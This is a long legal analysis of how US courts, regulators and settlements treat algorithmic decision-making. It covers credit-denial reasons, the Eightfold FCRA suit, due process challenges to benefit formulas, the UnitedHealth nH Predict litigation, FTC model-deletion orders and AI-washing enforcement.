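In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit whatever technology they use, even if a model is so complex that the lender itself can't tell why an applicant failed. It added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The bureau cited cases from long before machine learning, including *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), in which the Fifth Circuit held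 that telling a man his credit references were insufficient was too vague.

In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau said that lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample form when the listed reasons don't match the real ones, and that a broad label can also be inadequate. For instance, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough.

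It is harder to find out what the reasons were. In the example, the score is a sum of points, so anyone can see which factor lowered it most. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables that affect one another, and the lender has to run a second program to estimate how much each one contributed. Two such programs can rank the same variables differently. The bureau acknowledged in a footnote to the 2022 circular that these explanations are approximations. It said lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models, but did not say how close an approximation has to be. A lender could therefore send notices that give specific but wrong reasons without anyone realizing.

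The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, but the statute and Regulation B still require accurate reasons.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

An American employer generally has no duty to tell job applicants why it rejected them, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't create one because it covers only credit. Despite its name, the Fair Credit Reporting Act is broader and has covered reports to employers from the start. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced it, was worried about companies that kept files on millions of people's drinking, marriages and morals, often using information from their neighbours.

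The applicants' lawyers, Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues (2026), in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, therefore don't need to stretch the law from lending to hiring. They need to show that a software vendor is the kind of company it regulates. The act defines a "consumer report" as a communication that meets three conditions:

- It comes from a consumer reporting agency.
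- It bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living.
- Someone uses it, or expects to use it, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance or a job.

A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers for a fee so it can provide consumer reports to third parties.

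Eightfold's software gives each applicant a score from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success" in the job. The last two conditions look easy to meet, since the score describes a person and employers use it in hiring. The dispute is mostly about the first. Sagafi and colleagues allege that Eightfold combines applications with social media profiles, location data and records of people's internet activity, and that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone reads their applications. Applicants cannot see or correct the result.

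Eightfold denies being a consumer reporting agency. It argues that it sells software that employers build into their own hiring systems to analyse information candidates provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It also denies scraping social media (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, 2026). In a July brief, its lawyers wrote that "FCRA is a lasting solution — just to a different problem" (quoted in MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

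Two earlier disputes show why the source of the data matters. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed online profiles to recruiters without following the act. In 2015 the federal trial court now hearing the Eightfold case dismissed a claim against LinkedIn over a feature that helped recruiters find an applicant's former colleagues. One of its reasons was that LinkedIn's information came from its own dealings with its members, and the act exempts such information. Eightfold describes its product as similar to LinkedIn's, while the applicants describe it as similar to Spokeo's. Neither outcome binds the judge in the Eightfold case, and Spokeo's was a settlement rather than a ruling.

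Guidance that the CFPB issued in 2024 gives the applicants better support. The bureau said that a developer could count as a consumer reporting agency if it collects consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers, or if it generates the scores with data from other employers or public sources. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in 2025, but the link between the agency and the lawsuit is certain. The complaint quotes the guidance at length, and its signers include Seth Frotman, who was the bureau's general counsel when the guidance appeared.

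The statute's wording helps both sides. It defines an agency as a company that assembles or evaluates information and furnishes reports to third parties. Because evaluating is enough for the first part, Eightfold might meet it even if every fact came from the applicant's own résumé. The second part is harder to meet. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that a court could treat software built into an employer's own decision process much like an internal scoring tool. In that case there would hardly be a third party. The agent theory in *Mobley v. Workday* depends on the vendor doing the employer's own job, so a plaintiff who sued one vendor on both theories would have to explain how it was both the employer's agent and an outside supplier of reports.

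Even if the applicants won, job seekers would not get a right to reasons. Fortune (2026) compared the claim to the rule that credit agencies must explain a low score, but employers have different duties. Before rejecting someone because of a consumer report, an employer must give the person a copy and a summary of their rights, and the person can then dispute errors with the agency. The CFPB similarly distinguished between the two credit laws in its 2022 circular, which warned lenders that listing the factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for refusing a loan. Someone who received an Eightfold report could correct a wrong job title, but it is much less clear how they could dispute a prediction that they would do badly at the work.

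Vendors would still face large costs. ZwillGen says they would need certifications from every employer, procedures to ensure accuracy and a system for handling disputes. Applicants could also claim damages under the act of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, without proving that the software was biased or that they would otherwise have got the job.

Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to the federal district court that covers San Francisco, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green published *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) around the start of September. Because she must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, the factual dispute over social media data should not help Eightfold much. Eightfold has a better chance with its argument that the act doesn't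 cover such software, whatever data it uses.

### Benefit cuts and teachers' scores

People affected by a government's use of a formula can challenge it on constitutional grounds. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, meaning fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare payments count as property for this purpose, and that officials must give recipients their reasons and offer a hearing before stopping the payments. Judges have applied the same principle to software.

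In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after its Medicaid programme, which pays for their care, cut many of their budgets. The state had set the budgets with a formula based on past spending. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld an early order against the cuts because the state's notices had not properly explained why the budgets had fallen. In 2016 the trial judge ruled that the formula itself was unreliable enough to violate due process. Idaho had discarded most of its records as incomplete or implausible, and had not shown that the rest represented the people whose budgets it was setting.

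Houston's public schools used a private company's software to score teachers by their students' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The company treated the calculations as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no way to check whether their scores were right. Correcting a score was also difficult, since each teacher's score depended on everyone else's. The judge dismissed the teachers' other constitutional claims and did not order the company to reveal its method. He reasoned that the district could keep the software secret if it stopped dismissing teachers based on its scores. The district settled before trial and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers, so no court found that it had broken the law.

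The Arkansas home-care case often appears alongside these two, but the state's supreme court decided it on a different ground. Arkansas had let nurses decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed, then replaced their judgment with a computer assessment that sorted people into groups. Many lost hours although their condition had not improved. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the court upheld an order blocking the system because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice before adopting it. That duty comes from a state statute on how agencies make rules, which, like the Constitution, applies to government and not to insurers.

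None of these rulings requires a human to make the decision. In Idaho and Houston the question was whether the person affected could understand the result and contest it, and an accurate formula with clear notices and a proper appeal could have met that test. The stronger requirement that a machine not decide alone comes mostly from contracts and health insurance rules.

In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (2025), Mansi and Riedl studied 31 lawsuits and reported harms involving AI in American health care. They found that judges often stopped governments' tools fairly quickly, while private companies used theirs for longer and often stopped when individuals sued. The legal part of their sample has only twelve entries, and the main suits against UnitedHealth and Cigna each appear twice. But the pattern makes sense, because a judge who thinks a state is probably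 violating the Constitution can order it to stop within weeks, while patients suing an insurer first have to find a law that applies.

### Why the Constitution did not reach private insurers

Due process limits governments, and it applies to a private company's decisions only in special circumstances. The Supreme Court decided a closely parallel case in *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999). Pennsylvania law allowed private insurers to withhold payment for an injured worker's treatment while a reviewer decided whether the treatment was necessary. The Court held that an insurer that did so was not acting for the state, even though the state authorised and regulated the practice.

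Medicare Advantage is a harder case. Medicare is the federal health programme for older and disabled people, and in this part of it the government pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member and the insurers decide which care to cover. In *Grijalva v. Shalala* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that refusals of coverage by an earlier version of these plans were government action, so patients were entitled to due process. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 1999 and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Sullivan* and recent changes to the Medicare statute. Had the ruling stood, it would have been an obvious precedent for a suit over an insurer's algorithm.

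The parties then settled, and in 2003 Medicare turned much of their agreement into a rule. A private plan that wants to stop paying for a patient's stay in a nursing home must now give at least two days' written notice, and the patient can get a quick review from an outside body. The constitutional claim lost its force as a precedent but still changed what insurers have to do. Patients suing UnitedHealth have asked the company to account for these notices.

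### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to his family, UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, stopped paying for his nursing home care after less than three weeks, although his doctors thought he needed more. The family then paid for it until he died the next year. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth relied on a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, instead of doctors' judgment. They also allege that the program is wrong about 90% of the time, based on how often patients win their appeals. But few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average, so the figure is a poor measure of the program's overall accuracy.

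In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims. The Medicare Act preempts most state laws on private Medicare plans, so patients can't use state insurance or consumer law to argue that a plan mishandled a Medicare decision. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on what Medicare covers. He later confirmed that the patients can sue only over breaches of those documents. No court has decided whether UnitedHealth breached them.

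The patients' claim thus rests on the promise, as the Idaho claim rested on due process, but a promise is a weaker basis. It protects patients only if the insurer made it, and an insurer could avoid similar suits by changing the wording of next year's documents, as far as Medicare's administrators allow. In Idaho the quality of the formula was central to the case, whereas the UnitedHealth patients have to prove that a program made the decisions instead of doctors, however good or bad those decisions were.

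The rulings on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, follow from this. UnitedHealth asked to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, she thought splitting discovery would cause delay and more disputes about which evidence belonged to which phase.

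The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the nH Predict program works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether it was meant to replace doctors, along with the names of the people who developed it. UnitedHealth must also produce the records of its internal AI review board and evidence of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend how long care should last. The period covered begins in 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it started using the program, so that the patients can compare its practices before and after. Judge Elkins mentioned a 2024 Senate investigation that, by her description, found that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted the program. The timing suggests that the program may have contributed, but other changes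 in the same years could also have raised the rate.

UnitedHealth does not have to reveal the program's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because Elkins did not see how they were relevant to a contract claim. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* somewhat overstates the order in treating it as a sign that courts may make companies disclose how such tools work. The patients will learn a good deal about how the company used nH Predict but much less about how accurate its predictions were.

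By August 2026 the patients were arguing that everyone in the plans had overpaid, because they had bought insurance in which doctors made the decisions and received something worth less. This theory suits a class action, since the court would not have to work out what each patient lost when care ended. UnitedHealth responded by asking to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. Medicare reviews the bids on which the plans' premiums are based. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on August 17, the patients' lawyers objected that the request came more than a year after the deadline. They also cited an earlier insurance case in which Judge Tunheim had refused to apply the doctrine because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator.

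If UnitedHealth succeeds, the patients could probably still seek compensation for care they paid for themselves, but that would be harder to calculate for a whole class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until September 14 to submit expert evidence in support of a class. As of the August filing, they had not yet asked the court to certify one.

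### Rules that require a clinician

Medicare's administrators had dealt with part of the problem before the Lokken family sued. A rule they adopted in April 2023, which took effect for 2024, requires private Medicare plans to follow the coverage rules of ordinary Medicare. Plans must also base decisions about whether care is necessary on each patient's circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a doctor or another professional with suitable expertise must review the case.

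In a February 2024 memo to insurers, the administrators explained what this means for software. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it can't end the care based on the prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient's condition first. The administrators proposed more explicit rules on AI later that year but left them out of the final version in 2025.

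These rules came too late to help Gene Lokken, and although the federal prohibition is clear, later patients would also have trouble suing over it. The government can penalise a plan that breaks the rules, and a patient can appeal a refusal. But the preemption that removed most of the Lokken claims also blocks state-law suits that would amount to enforcing Medicare's rules. Patients can still enforce the promise in their plan documents.

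Several states have passed laws on this. Since 2025 California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a doctor or another qualified professional may make that decision. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal personally. Federal law generally preempts these laws for Medicare Advantage plans, so they would not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case. They also don't cover the many employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because the 1974 benefits law exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

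The dates make it hard to credit the lawsuits for all these rules. Medicare adopted its rule seven months before the Lokken suit was filed, and California's governor signed the state's law in September 2024, five months before the first significant ruling in that case. Legislators may have known of the suits, but they had no judgment to copy. News investigations into insurers' algorithms in early 2023 are at least as likely a source. Laws requiring doctors to review refusals are also much older than the algorithms.

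The private suits are more firmly linked, because one law firm, Clarkson, filed the cases against Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana within six months of one another in 2023. The Humana case also concerns nH Predict. The Cigna case involves a different program, which compared claims with a list of approved treatments. It mostly concerns employers' plans, so federal benefits law governs much of it. Its central argument is still similar, and rests on the promise in Cigna's plan documents that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed.

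Cigna's doctors did sign the refusals, but ProPublica reported in 2023 that they signed them in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If a signature is enough, an insurer can comply with most of these rules and promises at almost no cost while the software makes the decisions. In the UnitedHealth case, the patients allege that the company told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the length nH Predict forecast. The evaluation records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce should show whether the company gave that instruction, and what happened to employees who disagreed with the program.

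## Settlements and consent orders that work as rules

The patients suing UnitedHealth needed more than two years to win access to the company's records. When a regulator pursues a company over its software, the two sides usually settle well before that stage. Other companies' lawyers then read the consent order, and the agency's staff reuse its wording in the next case. The Federal Trade Commission has built a new remedy this way, requiring companies to destroy AI models developed with unlawfully obtained data, although the FTC Act does not mention models.

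### How one company's deal reaches others

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and it later used customers' photos to develop facial recognition software for business clients. The FTC alleged that Everalbum deceived customers by telling them that face recognition was off unless they turned it on, and by promising to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but keeping them.

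In January 2021 the FTC published *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), which lists the accusations, explains each term of the order and invites comments. The commissioners made the order final on May 6. Six days later, in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, Singer and Goodyear (2021) told clients of the law firm Weil that the order was a significant development because Everalbum had to destroy its models as well as the photos.

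Lawyers read the complaint to learn what conduct the agency objects to, and the order to learn what the agency will demand. Their clients can then change their practices before anyone investigates them. Clients have good reason to do so. Everalbum paid no fine, but it is bound by its order for twenty years and risks civil penalties each time it violates a term.

The FTC then copies the terms into later settlements. Robin Wetherill, a lawyer in the agency's privacy division, worked on the Everalbum settlement and signed the one with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid almost three years later. Company lawyers also pass what they learn on to other clients. Anthony DiResta signed the Rite Aid settlement for the company, and his *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) advises businesses on how the agency now treats AI.

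### Model deletion, from Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

Lawyers also call model deletion algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up its profits. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from it or from "any algorithm developed using it" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app whose users were told it would not collect identifying information. In July 2019 the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled with the FTC. According to the FTC's announcement, they had to delete the data and any "related work product". The firm had already shut down and did not contest its case, so the commissioners heard no opposing argument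 before issuing the first deletion order against a company that November. Their opinion noted that Kogan and Nix had already agreed to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

Orders to delete algorithms were not yet routine. In the same year, the commissioners voted 3–2 to let Google and YouTube keep algorithms that had learned from children's data, and 3–2 for a Facebook settlement that left its facial recognition technology alone. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who had dissented from both, called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" because the company had to give up "the fruits of its deception".

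The next order went further. Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers), allegedly collected children's data without properly telling their parents or getting consent. In 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any models built with the data. The destruction clause, reproduced in the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), is almost identical to Everalbum's. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) pointed out that the FTC had neither alleged that Kurbo trained anything on the data nor identified a model to destroy. The firm warned that deletion might become a standard penalty even where algorithms were not the problem.

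Ring, Amazon's home camera company, got milder terms in 2023. The FTC alleged that hundreds of employees and contractors could watch customers' videos, including some from bedrooms and bathrooms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) requires Ring to destroy only the models it can reasonably identify as derived from the videos. It also allows an exception where deletion is "technically infeasible", if Ring's chief executive explains why in a sworn statement. The FTC had announced that Ring would have to delete "data, models, and algorithms", so a company that relied on the announcement would have expected a stricter rule than the one Ring accepted.

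In December 2023 Rite Aid settled over facial recognition cameras meant to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, the system produced many false matches, and staff stopped a Black woman after it matched her with someone the chain's records described as a white woman with blonde hair. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. It also requires the company to destroy the images and the models derived from them, and tell others who received the images to do the same.

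| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook data | "any algorithms or equations" that came from the data "in whole or in part" | First order of this kind |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Deception about face recognition and deleted accounts | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" | "Affected Work Product" becomes a defined term |
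| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's data without proper notice or consent | The same, but using "Personal Information Collected from Children" | Everalbum's wording moves to a children's privacy law |
| Ring, 2023 | Poor security and access to private videos | Models "identified or reasonably identifiable" as coming from the videos | Narrower, with an exception |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Unfair use of facial recognition | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" | Wrong lies in the use; outsiders told to delete |

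The Rite Aid order matters most for other sectors, because the FTC's complaint was about careless use of the images and did not claim that the chain had obtained them illegally. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) notes that the order does not necessarily cover the software that made the false matches, which Rite Aid had bought from two vendors. That software would have to be deleted only if someone had also trained it on Rite Aid's images. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya still wanted the whole industry to treat the order as "a baseline", and Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quoted his statement two days after the settlement.

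### What deleting a model involves

The hard part of complying with a deletion order is identifying the files it covers. A company has to trace where each dataset went, which models engineers trained on it and which later models they built from those. Copies may also be in backups or on customers' machines. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum thirty days to delete photos from closed accounts and ninety to destroy its models. It also required the company to destroy "face embeddings", lists of numbers that represent a face, unless the user had agreed to them.

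A company cannot simply remove the offending photos from a trained model. During training, each photo slightly adjusts many of the model's internal values, and those adjustments mix with the ones from every other photo. Researchers have developed methods, known as machine unlearning, to remove the influence of particular data, but it is hard to verify that they worked. The reliable way to remove that influence is to destroy the model and train another without the data.

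Suppose a company trains a model on a million photos of faces, 10,000 of which it obtained by deception. Because the order covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, the company has to destroy the whole model. It may then train a replacement on the 990,000 photos it obtained lawfully. The company therefore has to pay for retraining, loses sales in the meantime, and perhaps ends up with a slightly less accurate model.

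Complying with a settlement that requires a company to delete a model can cost little. When its settlement was announced, Everalbum, by then operating as Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model that used no Ever photos. Retraining the largest general-purpose models would cost far more.

The FTC mostly relies on the company's word that it has deleted the models. Someone has to swear to this under penalty of perjury, and the agency can then demand records or interview staff. The company may keep material it needs as evidence in a lawsuit if it tells the agency what it kept.

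### A remedy falling out of favour

By early 2025 the FTC had used model deletion in at least nine settlements after Cambridge Analytica, according to Lee. Three of these came in 2024, with the antivirus company Avast, the telehealth company Cerebral and the location data broker X-Mode. Republicans and Democrats had both backed the remedy. Joseph Simons, a Republican, was chairman when the FTC began using it, and the commission approved the Kurbo case 5–0.

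Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025, was more doubtful about some of the terms that the agency had been copying. In a statement published with the FTC's *Mobilewalla Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), he argued that the FTC Act provides no basis for standards on how long companies can keep data. The paragraph on data retention in X-Mode's 2024 order limited each deletion deadline to the time reasonably necessary for the data's purpose and ruled out keeping data indefinitely. The May 2026 order against Kochava, another data broker, repeats most of that paragraph, including the duty to publish a schedule, but leaves out both limits.

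*FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, by three former regulators in the Yale Journal on Regulation, compares the two orders. It criticizes Kochava's list of sensitive locations for dropping schools and childcare, but the text it reproduces still includes them. The list actually drops prisons, union offices, ethnic associations, and services for refugees and immigrants, and adds military and federal law enforcement sites. A later agency can therefore copy an order closely and still change the policy in it.

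The dating site OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026. It had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The proposed order prohibits OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, from misrepresenting their data practices, but it imposes no fine and requires no compliance programme. On the day the settlement was announced, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford took this as a sign that the deletion remedy could disappear (*US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026).

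Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had destroyed any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything, although Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos. No order required Clarifai to destroy the models, so it probably did so because earlier cases had made this expected, though pressure from Congress may also explain it.

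Limits on keeping data also remain. In June 2026 the FTC finalised an order against Illuminate Education, a school software company that had exposed the data of more than ten million students. The law firm Alston & Bird told companies that data retention was now a target for enforcement.

### Texas and Massachusetts

In some states, including Texas and Massachusetts, the consumer protection law that the attorney general enforces directs courts to be guided by how the FTC and federal courts interpret the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Whether a consent order counts as an interpretation is open to argument, since it contains no ruling.

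In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software made serious errors by inventing information) of less than 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid nothing.

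For five years, Pieces must either explain what any such figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to check it. It must also warn hospitals about known harmful uses of its products. Hospitals can ask other vendors for the same information. But Texas relied on a general law against deception, so the settlement gives vendors little guidance on how accurate their software must be. A company that advertised a 5% error rate would satisfy the terms if it could prove that figure.

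In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts about the software it used to assess applicants. The state alleged that one input, the rate at which a college's former students default on their loans, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. It also alleged that the company automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and that its adverse action notices gave inaccurate reasons. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

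Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell published guidance in April 2024 saying that existing state law covered AI. The Earnest settlement turned that guidance into specific duties, such as testing models regularly and reporting to the state. Her office produced both documents, so the connection is certain. The allegation that Earnest failed to test its models also resembles the FTC's case against Rite Aid, but that alone does not prove that Massachusetts borrowed it.

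States have demanded model deletion but have not obtained it. When Texas sued Meta in 2022 over facial recognition on Facebook, it asked the court to make the company destroy any algorithm trained on Texans' faces. The $1.4 billion settlement in 2024 did not include deletion. Private plaintiffs have also asked for it, including authors in copyright suits and the mother who sued Character Technologies in *Garcia*.

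### False claims about AI

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for the practice of exaggerating a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. Three groups in the United States have pursued legal claims over AI washing, each under a different law.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Together they paid $400,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation over claims that its software took drive-through orders without human help when people were handling most of them. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of the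 shopping app Nate of raising over $42 million by promoting its AI when workers in the Philippines did most of the work.

The FTC followed in September 2024 with a group of cases it called Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. Such cases continued after the change of administration. In April 2025 accessiBe settled for $1 million over claims that its AI could make any website accessible to disabled people. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such cases classic fraud of the kind the agency has always pursued.

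Shareholders have to prove more than regulators do. They must show that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and that its false statements caused their losses. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let part of a shareholder suit proceed against Upstart, an online lender accused of exaggerating how well its AI model could handle changes in the economy. That ruling came before the first SEC settlement, so the shareholders cannot have copied the SEC.

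Investors' lawyers cannot rely much on a company's settlement with an agency. In *Lipsky v. Commonwealth United Pictures* (1976), the Second Circuit held that a plaintiff cannot use an agency's consent judgment as evidence against the same company, because no court decided the issues. Judges have since applied this rule with varying strictness. A settlement can still alert the lawyers to a false statement, but they must then prove for themselves that it was false.

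All three groups apply the rule, older than AI, that a company needs evidence for factual claims about its products. This is probably why these cases have survived a change of government when other AI cases have not. They have added little to the law, since a company that lied about employing a chemist would break the same rule.

### Are settlements a kind of law?

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's privacy settlements work as rules. After more than fifteen years of enforcement, they wrote, there were hardly any court rulings on the agency's privacy powers because nearly every case had settled. Privacy lawyers instead studied the settlements closely, compared their facts and advised clients from them, much as other lawyers use judgments. Solove and Hartzog also found that the FTC had been fairly consistent. It began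 by enforcing companies' own promises and gradually developed minimum standards that applied whether or not a company had promised anything.

Critics reply that this leaves out what makes common law trustworthy. Justin Hurwitz, in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016), objected that the agency chooses its targets and writes its own complaints, and no judge has to explain why one side's argument is better. A company may settle a weak case because a long fight would cost more. Several companies in the model deletion cases were in no position to fight. Cambridge Analytica was defunct, and Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before it settled.

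Congress partly sided with the critics in the FTC Act. The agency can seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the FTC has already ruled unlawful in a case against someone else, but not if that case ended in a consent order. In the Everalbum case, Chopra complained that the commissioners had approved scores of privacy settlements but had never turned them into a formal rule, so they could not fine even a flagrant first offender.

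The only appeals court to examine the question closely took a middle position. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a hotel group argued that it had received no fair warning of the FTC's data security standards. The Third Circuit agreed that consent orders gave little guidance on what the law required, because they admit no liability and mostly prescribe future conduct. But it thought a company could see from the FTC's complaints that the commissioners considered practices like its own unlawful. On that reasoning, the Everalbum complaint gave other companies warning not to mislead people about facial recognition, but it did not establish that a court would make them destroy their models.

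It is unclear whether a court would uphold an FTC order to destroy a model. Slaughter said the power came from the FTC's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". The Supreme Court gives the agency wide discretion over its orders, but in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946) it sent back an order that made a coat maker give up a misleading brand name, because the agency had not properly considered whether a milder remedy would do. A company ordered to destroy a model could make the same argument. The argument would be strongest in cases the FTC brings directly in court, because *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) held that the power to seek injunctions does not let the agency recover money for past wrongs. The FTC's best answer is that a company still using the model is still benefiting from the wrong, so an order to destroy it addresses present conduct.

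Including a term in dozens of settlements does not make it lawful. For years, companies agreed to FTC orders requiring a "reasonable" security programme. The medical laboratory LabMD refused, and in 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against it as too vague to enforce. A duty to destroy certain models is much more specific, so it would not fail for the same reason.

In *The Deletion Remedy*, Daniel Wilf-Townsend objects that the penalty can be wildly disproportionate because it applies in full however little the illicit data contributed to the model. The Everalbum order, for example, covers models trained on any Ever user's face, including the faces of users who had agreed. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to weigh how culpable the company was, what deletion would cost it and whether a narrower remedy would work. The Ring exception is a small step in that direction.

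Supporters reply that a milder remedy would invite abuse. If a company had to delete only the photos, it could collect them illegally, train its model and keep the benefit. This argument is strong when the data is the main source of the model's value, as with Everalbum, and much weaker when the data contributes only a tiny share.

Lee, whose article the review site Jotwell discussed together with Wilf-Townsend's, adds that deletion can fail to penalize the company at fault. Kurbo, for example, may have had no model to delete. Where a model does exist, other businesses that did nothing wrong may have built products on it and would lose them. Deletion may still be right in some cases, but these objections make it a poor standard clause. In 2022 the FTC considered writing the remedy into a regulation, which would have exposed it to public argument and a court challenge, but it has not done so.

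### The Rytr reversal

In September 2024, as part of Operation AI Comply, the FTC accused Rytr, which sells a writing assistant, of offering a tool that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed and possibly false customer review. Rytr settled, and in December the agency finalised an order banning it from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials. Ferguson voted against both the complaint and the settlement, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action*.

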